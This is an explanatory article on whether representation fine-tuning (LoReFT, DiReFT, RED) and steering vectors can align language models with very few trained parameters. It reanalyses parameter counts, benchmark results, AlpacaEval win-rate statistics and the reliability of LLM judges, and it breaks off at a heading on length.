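# Can interventions with very few trained parameters align a language model? What the claims for representation fine-tuning and steering vectors show

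## How can so few trained numbers change what a language model does?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model will continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then adjust it until it follows instructions, declines dangerous requests and generally behaves as they intend. Researchers call this second stage alignment, though the word also covers harder questions about what a system ends up pursuing. The standard method for this stage is fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of good answers. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights (also called parameters), the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has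 6,738,415,616 of them.

Some researchers claim that developers can change what a language model does without changing any of its weights. In *ReFT*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) froze the weights of Llama-2 7B and trained a separate set of numbers amounting to 0.0039% of the model. They reported a higher score on an instruction-following test than full fine-tuning achieved. Their method, representation fine-tuning (ReFT), edits the values that the model computes on its way to an answer. Steering vectors, an older and simpler kind of edit, often use only 4,096 numbers. These figures suggest that aligning a trained model might take only a small change, but judging that requires knowing what the trained numbers act on.

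### Inside the model

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama-2 7B, each vector has 4,096 entries, a number called the model's width. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer computes a correction for each vector and adds it to that vector. Part of the correction comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part comes from a small network that processes each token separately.

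Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total that passes from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is a hidden representation, or activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's representation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

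A 50-token prompt produces 1,600 hidden representations in Llama-2 7B, which together contain about 6.5 million numbers. A different prompt produces different representations, but the weights stay the same.

### Four ways to change behaviour

The easiest way to change what the model does is to write a different prompt. This requires no training, but it changes the model's hidden representations, which in turn change the answer.

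Full fine-tuning sits at the other extreme. Every weight may move, and the result is a second model as large as the first.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual economy. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and LoRA freezes such a matrix W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + AB

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, A has 4,096 rows and r columns, and B has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r, the rank, is small. With r = 4, A and B contain 32,768 numbers in total, compared with 16,777,216 in W. But the correction AB then depends on only four directions in its input and can change the output in only four directions. After training, the developer can add AB to W and run the model at its original speed.

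The remaining option is to leave the weights alone and edit the representations while the model runs. The intervention replaces h with a changed version at a chosen layer and chosen tokens, and the later layers then process the altered input as usual.

### Steering vectors

The simplest edit adds the same vector every time:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, with as many entries as h, and α is the steering factor, a single number that sets how strongly v is applied. A negative α applies v in the opposite direction.

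There are two main ways to get v. The first needs no training. A researcher collects prompts that show some behaviour and matching prompts that do not, records the hidden representations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent)

An early version called activation addition uses a single pair of contrasting prompts. These vectors are not trained by gradient descent, so strictly speaking they have no trained parameters, although 4,096 numbers have still been fitted to data.

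The second way is to train v. The researcher freezes the model, shows it prompts with the desired responses, and adjusts v step by step until those responses become more probable. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, used 72 examples for each concept they wanted a model to bring into its answers. They also collect results on AxBench, a benchmark on which a language model grades such steering from 0 to 2. On Gemma2-9B, a Google model, difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.322 and trained vectors averaged 0.788.

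The factor α matters at least as much. Vectors trained with α fixed at 1 scored 0.024 on the same model. The vectors that scored 0.788 were trained with factors sampled from a range, and the researchers then searched for the best α for each vector. Bao and colleagues propose training α along with v to avoid that search.

The number of trained parameters, here 4,096 out of 6.7 billion, doesn't measure how far the edit moves h. Bao and colleagues' condition for stable training is that αv stays on the same scale as the representation, however wide the model is. An edit of that size can replace much of what the model had computed for a token.

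### LoReFT and DiReFT

A steering vector adds the same thing whatever the prompt. LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT*, makes the edit depend on the representation it finds:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

W now denotes a small trained matrix, unrelated to the model's own weights. R and W each have r rows and d columns, where d is the width. The vector b contains r numbers. The rows of R are perpendicular to one another and have length one, so they define r directions in the d-dimensional space of representations.

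In the formula, Rh gives the current position of h along those r directions, and Wh + b gives its target position. Subtracting the first from the second gives the required change, which Rᵀ converts back into a full-width vector. Suppose that h is (2, 1, 5), r is 1, and R picks out the first coordinate. If Wh + b is 7, the edit changes h to (7, 1, 5). In practice the directions do not line up with single coordinates, but the edit still changes h only along those r directions. With r = 4 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it leaves the other 4,092 directions unchanged.

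The idea comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers in this field test whether a direction represents a concept by running the model on two inputs and replacing the value along that direction in one run with the value from the other. LoReFT makes the same kind of replacement but learns the new value instead of copying it from another run. Training adjusts R, W and b to make the example answers more probable, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

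Wu and colleagues also define a plainer variant, DiReFT:

h ← h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

DiReFT drops LoReFT's requirement that the rows of R be perpendicular, and it does not subtract Rh. As a result, it adds to the hidden representation along r directions, whereas LoReFT overwrites the representation's existing values along its r directions. "ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models" describes DiReFT as LoRA applied directly to hidden representations, at selected tokens only.

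An appendix to *ReFT* tests how much the dependence on h helps by simplifying the formula. It uses LLaMA-7B, an older Meta model, and reports average accuracy over four sets of arithmetic problems. With h + Rᵀb, which amounts to a steering vector in each layer, accuracy was 31.3%. Overwriting the subspace with a constant, h + Rᵀ(b − Rh), gave 37.1%, and the full formula gave 42.6%. The simpler versions ran on settings chosen for the full one, so the gaps may somewhat overstate LoReFT's advantage. The ordering is still what one would expect if dependence on the input helps.

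LoReFT edits only the first p and last s tokens of the prompt, and none of the tokens that the model generates. In the chat model that the researchers released, p and s are both 5. The template in Stanford NLP's *pyreft*, the instructions for the accompanying software, puts a fixed preamble ("Below is an instruction that describes a task") before each user's request and a fixed closing label after it. In a model of this type, a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first five tokens have the same representations, and receive the same edits, for every request. Only the edits to the last five tokens, which come after the request, can depend on what the user asked.

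### Counting the numbers

R and W each hold r × d numbers and b holds r, so one LoReFT unit has 2rd + r trained numbers. For Llama-2 7B at rank 4, that is 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 32,772, which matches the software's output in the example on the package page, pyvene's *pyreft*. A DiReFT unit has the same number. The chat model has units in four of its 32 layers, with one for the prefix tokens and one for the suffix tokens in each layer. The eight units have 262,176 trained numbers in total, or 0.0039% of the model's parameter count.

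*ReFT* reports that its LoRA baseline trains 0.1245% of the model's parameters, which is 8,388,608 numbers. Applying LoRA at rank 16 to two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in every layer, or at rank 8 to four, would give that total.

| Intervention on Llama-2 7B | Trained numbers | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 0.00006% |
| One rank-4 LoReFT unit | 32,772 | 0.0005% |
| LoReFT, four layers, one shared unit in each | 131,088 | 0.0019% |
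| LoReFT, four layers, separate prefix and suffix units | 262,176 | 0.0039% |
| RED (a scale and a shift for every coordinate, in every layer) | 262,144 | 0.0039% |
| LoRA as listed in *ReFT* | 8,388,608 | 0.1245% |
| Full fine-tuning | 6,738,415,616 | 100% |

RED is an earlier representation-editing method, and Wu and colleagues sized LoReFT to match it.

LoRA has 32 times as many trained numbers as LoReFT in this comparison because it is applied in more places. At the same rank, the two methods are almost the same size in each place. A rank-4 LoRA on one square matrix has 32,768 numbers, four fewer than a rank-4 LoReFT unit. All the LoReFT units together have about as many numbers as the larger LoRA has in a single layer. A LoRA trained on only eight matrices at rank 4 would be just as small as the LoReFT. So when a paper compares a tiny LoReFT with a large LoRA, the difference in size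 reflects the experimenters' choices about where to intervene and at what rank, and doesn't show that weight updates need more numbers.

The published parameter count for LoReFT's main instruction-following run does not match the published settings. The table of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) marks tied weights as the best choice, along with rank 4 and layers 3, 9, 18 and 24. According to an appendix, tying prefix to suffix halves the parameter count. With those settings LoReFT should have 131,088 trained numbers, or 0.0019%, but the results table gives 0.0039%. The formal definition in the main text does not produce that figure either. Under that definition, an untied model trains one unit for each edited position, which would mean 40 units and about 0.02%. For the reasoning tests, the settings do match the published count, since one shared rank-8 unit in each of the 32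 layers gives the reported 0.031%.

The released files support the larger parameter count. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, zhengxuanzenwu published *Loreft1k-Llama-2-7b-hf*, a version trained on 1,000 examples. It has eight weight files, two for each of four layers. Each file is 100 kilobytes, about the size expected for a rank-4 unit with one matrix stored at two bytes per number and the other at four. A second copy, pyvene's *reft_chat7b_1k*, has the same eight files. Having two files per layer suggests that the prefix and suffix have separate units. Stanford NLP's web page for the project also gives 262,000 parameters for the 1,000-example model.

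For the main run, on the full training set, the only evidence is the published percentage, which is the same. The "tied" entry in the table is most likely wrong, or describes the search for settings rather than the final run. The discrepancy matters little, because if the weights were tied, the intervention was half the reported size and the claim about its size would be stronger.

### Why a small edit goes a long way

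Adding "answer in French" to a question changes every word of the reply without training any parameters. The ability to write French was already in the weights, and a few extra tokens were enough to bring it out. A representation edit also draws on what is already in the weights, but it allows finer control because it can set a token's vector to values that perhaps no text would produce.

An edit to a prompt token affects the answer through the later layers and through attention. If the edit is made to the last prompt token at layer 3, nearly thirty layers remain. Each computes its correction from a running total that now contains the edit, so the change compounds from layer to layer. The edit also affects every token the model goes on to generate, because each one attends to the prompt. For each earlier token, each layer stores two vectors computed from that token's representation, a key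 and a value. The layer compares a new token with the keys to set weights, then uses those weights to mix the values into the new token's representation. The model computes keys and values once and keeps them in the KV cache, so an edit to a prompt token alters its entries in all the layers above for the length of the answer. Bao and colleagues describe prompt-only edits as working mainly by implicitly editing this cache.

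Billions of frozen weights process whatever the 262,176 trained numbers change, so any skill that appears in the answer has to come largely from the frozen weights. Stanford NLP calls it "unexpected" that edits to the prompt alone could control long answers. It guesses that it may be enough for the first few tokens to be in the right state, and that instruction-tuning may mostly transfer style onto abilities the model gained in pretraining. *ReFT* leaves tracing the actual causal paths to later research.

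There is better evidence that editing a few positions can be enough. Bao and colleagues trained steering vectors for ten concepts on each of three models and varied which tokens they applied the vectors to. On Gemma2-9B, editing only the first two and last two prompt tokens scored 0.92 out of 2 overall, while editing every token of the prompt and answer scored 0.86. On Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, editing the four tokens scored 1.16 and editing every token scored 0.93. These are the best results from a grid of settings. The prompts were also short, averaging 17 tokens for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, so four tokens made up a good part of each prompt.

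An early edit can also work less well when the prompt is long. When Bao and colleagues used arithmetic prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the four-token edit fell behind the full-sequence one by 0.49 to 0.64 on Gemma2-9B, though it stayed ahead on Qwen2.5-32B. Long answers may be a problem too. On the arithmetic tests, where the model writes out its reasoning before the result, LoReFT reached 42.6% on LLaMA-7B, compared with 46.9% for LoRA. Wu and colleagues suspect that an edit confined to the prompt has less effect as the answer grows, but they also name the difficulty of the problems as a cause, and their experiment does not separate the two.

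## What did the instruction-following experiments report?

The claim that a tiny edit can match ordinary fine-tuning at following instructions goes back to February 2024, when *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RED. The Fudan University team behind RED is different from the team behind ReFT, although both papers' first authors are named Wu.

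In symbols, RED's scale-and-shift edit uses a multiplier s and an addition b:

h ← s ⊙ h + b

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of s multiplies the matching entry of h. RED applies this edit to the output of each layer's small per-token network. Training starts with every entry of s at 1 and every entry of b at 0, so the edit has no effect at first.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B in three ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA and RED. Their training data came from UltraFeedback, which contains 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written answers rated by GPT-4. They kept the best-rated answer to each prompt.

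They then ran the three models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 fairly simple requests. GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each request with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and picks the better. The win rate is the share of requests on which GPT-4 prefers the model's answer. It was 80.93% for full fine-tuning, 81.48% for LoRA and 81.69% for RED. RED's lead over LoRA comes to about two requests out of 805, so the result supports only the claim that RED performs about as well as LoRA.

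RED did less well on questions with known answers. On the six such tests in the Open LLM Leaderboard, RED averaged 54.09, against 55.13 for LoRA and 56.19 for full fine-tuning. On one of them, a set of grade-school maths problems called GSM8K, RED got 11.90% right, LoRA 15.01% and full fine-tuning 16.22%. RED beat LoRA only on TruthfulQA, which the researchers had also used to decide which checkpoint of each model to keep. Without TruthfulQA, RED trails LoRA by an average of 1.8 points instead of 1.0.

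The experiments also included MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10. On the first turn, RED averaged 5.73, LoRA 5.86 and full fine-tuning 5.69. On the second turn, the scores fell to 2.95, 2.99 and 3.02. The main text reports only the first-turn scores, and the rest are in an appendix. The three methods scored about the same as each other on both turns, but all scored very low on the second. The training examples were single exchanges, which may be why none of the models coped with a follow-up question.

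### LoReFT's higher scores

*ReFT* kept RED's base model, training data and test, but replaced its edit with LoReFT and DiReFT. To avoid tuning to the final test, the researchers chose their settings on a different instruction dataset, Alpaca-52K, using the older LLaMA-7B. They report the average of two training runs with different random seeds. They copied the scores for full fine-tuning, LoRA and RED from the RED paper.

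| Model | Share of weights trained | Win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | not applicable | 86.30% |
| Llama-2 7B with LoReFT | 0.0039% | 85.60% |
| Llama-2 7B with DiReFT | 0.0039% | 84.85% |
| Llama-2 7B with LoReFT, half the rank | 0.0019% | 84.12% |
| Llama-2 7B with LoReFT, 1,000 examples | 0.0039% | 81.91% |
| Llama-2 7B with RED | 0.0039% | 81.69% |
| Llama-2 7B with LoRA | 0.1245% | 81.48% |
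| Llama-2 Chat 13B (Meta) | not applicable | 81.10% |
| Llama-2 7B, full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.93% |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B (Meta) | not applicable | 71.40% |

The researchers concluded that LoReFT outperformed every fine-tuning method in the comparison, which is a stronger claim than RED's. Its lead over LoRA is 4.1 points, or about 33 requests. Halving the rank lowered LoReFT's score by 1.5 points. Cutting the training data to 1,000 examples, about one sixty-fourth of the full set, lowered it by 3.7 points, but LoReFT still matched a LoRA trained on the full set. That run took 18 minutes on one GPU. The table doesn't include a LoRA trained on 1,000 examples, so the result could be specific to LoReFT, or a thousand examples could be enough for any method to do well on AlpacaEval.

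The oddest result is in the last row of the table, where LoReFT trained on 1,000 examples beat Llama-2 Chat 7B, Meta's own aligned version of the same base model, by more than ten points. Meta also trained its chat models to refuse dangerous requests and hold longer conversations, and a test made of single, simple requests barely measures either. The ranking is evidence of how GPT-4 rates answers to such requests, but it can't show that 18 minutes of training aligned the model better than Meta's training did.

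### The same methods on other tasks

Outside instruction-following, LoReFT got its best results on commonsense questions. The models were trained on a mixture of eight multiple-choice datasets and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% across the eight datasets, compared with 74.7% for LoRA. It also beat LoRA on LLaMA-13B (83.3% to 80.5%), Llama-2 7B (81.8% to 77.6%) and Llama-3 8B (86.6% to 80.8%).

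These leads are smaller against DoRA, a refinement of LoRA that trailed LoReFT by 1.3 to 2.1 points across the four models. On LLaMA-7B, about a third of LoReFT's overall lead over LoRA comes from one dataset, HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage. LoReFT scored 93.1% on it and LoRA scored 78.1%.

LoReFT and LoRA scored about the same on GLUE, a set of sentence-classification tasks. These tests used RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019. On RoBERTa-base, LoReFT averaged 84.2 and LoRA 84.7, while on RoBERTa-large, LoReFT averaged 88.2 and LoRA 88.1.

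Arithmetic is where LoReFT lost, and its overall deficit on LLaMA-7B hides a good deal of variation:

| Arithmetic test | LoReFT, 7B | LoRA, 7B | LoReFT, 13B | LoRA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 21.4% | 18.9% | 23.6% | 18.5% |
| GSM8K | 26.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% | 47.5% |
| MAWPS | 76.2% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| SVAMP | 46.8% | 52.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| Average | 42.6% | 46.9% | 49.6% | 51.1% |

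GSM8K, whose problems usually take several steps, accounts for most of LoReFT's shortfall. LoReFT scores higher on AQuA, but AQuA's questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%, and neither method did much better than that. On the larger model, LoReFT almost catches up on MAWPS and SVAMP but stays more than nine points behind on GSM8K. The researchers took the smaller overall gap at 13B as a sign that their method improves with model size, though two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The pattern fits both of their explanations for the shortfall, that a prompt-only edit has less effect over a long answer and that the problems are harder.

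Arithmetic was also where the input-independent versions of LoReFT fell well short of the full formula. But when Wu and colleagues ablated RED by removing its multiplier, which left one fixed vector to add in each layer, the average score over three GLUE tasks fell only from 82.4 to 81.1. Removing the addition instead lowered it to 70.0. An edit that doesn't depend on its input may therefore be nearly enough to classify sentences but far from enough for multi-step problems. The two ablations used different models and different edits, so this comparison is not controlled.

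### Tests since 2024

All of these results date from 2024, and the instruction-following ones rest on a single base model from 2023. Later researchers have mostly built on the method. *HEFT* (2025) lists a variant for federated learning, in which many parties train a model without pooling their data, and another meant to stop separately learned skills from interfering with each other. *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning* (2025) addresses the method's weakness on reasoning. It argues that the first and last tokens are a poor place to edit because their influence on the answer is uncertain, and it instead chooses positions by analysing how information flows through the model. Its tests used arithmetic and commonsense questions with LLaMA and Mistral models, not open-ended instructions.

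*From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of steering methods, rates LoReFT positively for both reliability and generalisation, but cites only the original paper for each rating. It includes arithmetic in the evidence for generalisation, although LoReFT trailed LoRA on arithmetic tasks. Reruns of the AlpacaEval comparison on a current model by anyone outside the original teams are hard to find, if any exist.

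The most useful follow-up is *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the original ReFT paper. The researchers wanted to serve many personalised models efficiently. Editing only the prompt takes less compute than editing every token the model generates, so they trained DiReFT and LoRA each in two versions, one acting on all the prompt tokens and the other on both the prompt and the answer.

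They also changed the method, settling on DiReFT as the most effective form, which reverses the 2024 ranking. They fixed a flaw in how ReFT began training as well. The original random starting values immediately altered the model's behaviour, so the first part of training went into undoing that. The 2024 scores may therefore understate what the method can do.

These experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, all from 2024, so they did not test current systems. One setup, rank-1 DiReFT in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, trains 262,176 parameters, which is exactly the original budget used for the 2024 chat model.

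Lanpouthakoun and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on Tülu-3, an open instruction dataset. They scored it on three tests that need no LLM judge: GSM8K; MMLU, which asks multiple-choice knowledge questions; and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer obeys explicit constraints, such as a word limit. The parameter counts in the table below follow from the model's dimensions.

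| Method | Tokens it acts on | Trained numbers | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiReFT, rank 1 | prompt | 262,176 | 43.6 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 48.9 |
| DiReFT, rank 1 | all | 262,176 | 40.1 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
| DiReFT, rank 16 | prompt | 4,194,816 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| DiReFT, rank 16 | all | 4,194,816 | 52.3 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | all | 2,621,440 | 49.2 | 54.7 | 44.8 | 49.6 |
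| LoRA, rank 16 | all | 41,943,040 | 53.4 | 51.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 |

The average scores support the parity claim fairly well. The smallest prompt-only edit scored within a point of rank-1 LoRA and 2.5 points below a LoRA with 160 times as many trained parameters. But on IFEval, the most direct test of instruction-following here, it trailed those two LoRAs by about six and ten points. Its strong GSM8K score offsets that gap in the average. Raising the prompt-only edit to rank 16 did not improve its IFEval score, and only the rank-16 edit that also acted on the answer came close to the larger LoRA.

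Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.3 on the same three tests, about 20 points above everything in the table. In 2024, the models with few trained parameters had beaten Meta's chat model on AlpacaEval. The two studies used different base models and training data, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the AlpacaEval ranking as a general measure of instruction following.

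Lanpouthakoun and colleagues conclude that prompt-only and all-token training do not differ significantly on these tests (p = 0.083). They pooled 16 pairs of runs across two model sizes. On the 8B model alone, the all-token version scored higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the non-significant result is weak evidence that the two are equal.

The experiments also measured loss on held-out Tülu-3 answers, where lower loss means the model predicts the answers better. On the instruction-tuned 8B model, a rank-1 LoRA reached a loss of 0.624. All-token DiReFT needed rank 16 and more trained parameters than that LoRA to reach the same loss, so this representation edit had no size advantage over a small LoRA on this measure.

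When the researchers trained directly on GSM8K, the arithmetic shortfall reappeared. At rank 8, LoRA on all tokens got 60.8% right and prompt-only DiReFT got 47.7%. Letting DiReFT act on the answer as well raised its score to 57.2%, closing nearly three-quarters of the gap. This is the best evidence so far for the first of ReFT's two explanations, that confining the edit to the prompt causes the shortfall. But that explanation is hard to square with the Tülu-3 runs, where prompt-only DiReFT had the higher GSM8K scores. One untested possibility is that a restricted edit disturbs the base model's arithmetic less during general training, but also learns less when trained on arithmetic itself.

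With reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers, acting on all tokens had a smaller average advantage of about two points. These numbers deserve less weight because the main results give 53.5% on GSM8K for a rank-8 LoRA trained this way, while an appendix gives 73.3% for what appears to be the same setting. The reported scores are also nearly equal on MATH, a harder set of problems, which would count against difficulty as the cause of the shortfall. But on Llama 3.1 8B, the MATH scores are similar because neither version learned much. None of the prompt-only models beat the untrained model's 17.1%, and the all-token models did so by less than a point at best.

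Long writing was the hardest test for prompt-only editing. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write to a requested length and expected the effect of a prompt edit to fade as the text went on. With LoRA, the effect did not fade, and the prompt-only version kept to the requested length as well as the all-token version at every length. Prompt-only DiReFT failed by writing far too much. On most requests for 2,000 words or more, it ran on until it hit the 32,768-token limit, and its quality scores for the longest pieces fell below the untrained model's. DiReFT on all tokens did not have this problem.

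So dilution is at most part of why long answers cause trouble. The edit still had a large effect thousands of tokens later, but the model had learned to write at length rather than to the requested length. Giving DiReFT eight times the rank did not help. LoRA's direct access to the attention layers does not explain the difference either, since a prompt-only LoRA confined to the other matrices still worked. The researchers conjecture that LoRA changes how the model encodes the prompt, whereas DiReFT adds a fixed signal. That account is incomplete, because what DiReFT adds also depends on the representation it edits. The researchers leave the mechanism to future work.

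## What does a win rate from an LLM judge measure?

The 2024 evidence that LoReFT matches or beats ordinary fine-tuning at following instructions comes from AlpacaEval 1.0, where LoReFT scored 85.60% and LoRA scored 81.48%. Each percentage is a win rate over 805 choices by GPT-4. Those choices depend partly on chance, on which answers GPT-4 compared, and on which kinds of answer it tends to pick.

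### How AlpacaEval produces a percentage

The requests are slightly modified versions of those in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an earlier system that uses language models to simulate human feedback. They originally came from five public datasets of instructions and conversations. On the official results page, Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the maintainers call them diverse but mainly simple.

According to the documentation for *AlpacaEval*, the model under test answers each of 805 requests once. The software pairs each answer with a stored answer to the same request from text-davinci-003, shuffles the two so that neither model always comes first, and asks GPT-4 to rank them. GPT-4 runs at temperature 0, so it always picks its most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness from its rankings. The model under test scores 1 if GPT-4 prefers its answer, 0 if GPT-4 prefers the stored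 answer, and a half if the two are identical. The win rate is the average of these scores, so text-davinci-003 itself would score 50%.

GPT-4 has no answer key, so this procedure doesn't check whether an answer is correct. A slightly better answer also adds as much to the score as a far better one.

In January 2024, a month before the RED paper, the maintainers made AlpacaEval 2.0 the default. It uses GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the reference, which is much harder to beat than text-davinci-003. It also records the judge's probability that the tested model's answer is better, instead of a plain win or loss. The RED and ReFT teams both used the older version.

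### How much of a four-point gap could be chance?

A different set of 805 requests of the same kind would have given every model a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a win rate p over n requests, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For LoReFT this gives √(0.856 × 0.144/805) = 0.0124, or 1.24 percentage points, and for LoRA it gives 1.37 points. If the two sets of verdicts are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(1.24² + 1.37²) = 1.85 points. The actual gap is 4.12 points, or 2.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by that much, in one direction or the other, about once in 40 tries. The same calculation works for the other scores in *ReFT*:

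| Comparison on AlpacaEval 1.0 | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT over full fine-tuning | 4.67 | 1.86 | 2.5 |
| LoReFT over LoRA | 4.12 | 1.85 | 2.2 |
| LoReFT over RED | 3.91 | 1.84 | 2.1 |
| DiReFT over LoRA | 3.37 | 1.86 | 1.8 |
| LoReFT at half the rank over LoRA | 2.64 | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| LoReFT over DiReFT | 0.75 | 1.77 | 0.4 |
| LoReFT with 1,000 examples over LoRA | 0.43 | 1.93 | 0.2 |

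Researchers usually treat a gap of about two standard errors as the threshold for a real difference. The main LoReFT run's lead over each of its three rivals is slightly above that threshold, but DiReFT and the half-rank LoReFT do not reach it. On this test, the 1,000-example model is indistinguishable from LoRA, and LoReFT from DiReFT.

LoReFT's score averages two training runs, which reduces its standard error and could bring its lead over LoRA to as much as 2.5 standard errors. But this calculation leaves out how much a score would change if someone repeated the training.

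It also treats the two models as if they had answered different requests, when they answered the same ones. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the requests where one model won and the other lost. LoReFT lost about 116 requests and LoRA about 149. If those losses were unrelated, the models would share about 21 of them, and the verdicts would differ on about 220 requests. But both models started from the same base and trained on the same data, so they probably fail on many of the same requests. If they shared 73 losses, the verdicts would differ on only 119 requests, with 76 in LoReFT's favour and 43 in LoRA's. LoReFT would still lead by 33 requests, but that lead would now be three standard errors.

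The published percentages alone are not enough to run this test, but AlpacaEval's software saves the verdict on every request, so anyone with the files for both models could run it.

The 1,000-example LoReFT model's lead over LoRA comes to three or four requests, which is too small to rule out chance even if the two models are compared request by request. If their results differed on only four requests and LoReFT won all four, that would be like four tosses of a fair coin all landing the same way, which happens one time in eight.

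The 95% interval for that gap runs from 3.3 points behind LoRA to 4.2 points ahead, so a tie on AlpacaEval shows that the two are within about four points of each other, not that they are equal. Narrowing that margin to one point would take more than 11,000 requests without pairing the results by request.

### What a weak reference hides

Two models with the same win rate have beaten text-davinci-003 equally often, but nobody has compared them with each other. GPT-4 might prefer the same model's answer on every request that both models won, and their win rates would still be equal.

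*Xwin-LM-13B-V0.1* reports win rates for several systems against three references. Against text-davinci-003, GPT-4 won 95.28% of the time and ChatGPT won 89.37%, a gap of six points. But when GPT-4 was the reference, ChatGPT won only 16.60% of the time. Both models beat the weak reference so often that their scores had little room to differ.

The ranking of models can also change depending on which model they are compared against. Xwin's 13B model scored 91.76% against text-davinci-003, below GPT-4's score, yet it won 55.30% of its direct comparisons with GPT-4. Xwin's developers had an obvious interest in the 55.30% figure, but not in ChatGPT's figure.

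The same compression affects LoReFT's most quoted result, a win rate within a point of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 86.30% on AlpacaEval 1.0. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wins only 9.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. LoReFT might match that or do much worse, and we can't tell which from its score on version 1.0.

### How well do judges agree with people?

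The main argument for LLM judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. AlpacaEval's developers paid crowd workers to compare pairs of answers to about 650 requests, with four workers on each pair. GPT-4 matched the majority view 69.2% of the time, while a single worker matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A thousand GPT-4 comparisons took 24 minutes and cost $13.60, while the workers took about ten hours and cost $300. Across 22 models, win rates based on GPT-4's votes had a correlation of 0.94 with those based on human votes.

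That is good evidence that GPT-4 can tell strong models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that it can judge small gaps. The 22 models ranged from an untuned LLaMA 7B to OpenAI's own systems, and a judge could rank these almost correctly and still favour one of two similar models by a few points.

GPT-4's advantage over a single worker also comes largely from consistency. People often disagree about which response in a pair is better, but much of that disagreement cancels out over hundreds of requests. GPT-4 differs from people more systematically, so averaging does not remove the difference. *AlpacaEval*'s documentation estimates that GPT-4's usual choice differs from the usual human choice on 28.4% of pairs, and adds that this is probably an overestimate.

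The same experiment also tested a simple rule as a judge: always pick the longer answer. The rule matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, only seven percentage points less than GPT-4. The crowd workers favoured longer answers and answers with lists. The developers suspect that this reflects how they collected the ratings more than what people want.

Studies from 2026 find that LLM judges' agreement with people varies a great deal with the task. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat. The comparable figure for two people is about 81% excluding ties and 63% including them, according to *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots. For question answering, *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) reports 95% agreement between an LLM judge and human raters, with no significant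 difference in 14 of 15 comparisons. Judging these answers is easier than choosing between two open-ended ones because most of the questions have a definite answer.

Other studies found much weaker agreement between LLM judges and humans. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges assessed whether two database entries refer to the same thing. Two human annotators agreed almost perfectly. When the prompt showed the entries' labels, the judges' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.23 to 0.41 on matching pairs, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 on non-matching pairs. One of the judges was Claude Opus 4.7, so the problem is not confined to older models. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. The researchers conclude that human inconsistency is unlikely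 to explain why two locally run judges disagreed with the human raters.

The choice of judge matters as well. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time at temperature 1, a setting that allows random variation, while different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. AlpacaEval runs its judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the random variation but doesn't address disagreement between judges. These studies didn't test GPT-4 on AlpacaEval's requests, so their results can't be used to correct its scores. But they make it risky to assume that the 2023 agreement figures apply to a different task or a narrower gap.

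### Length

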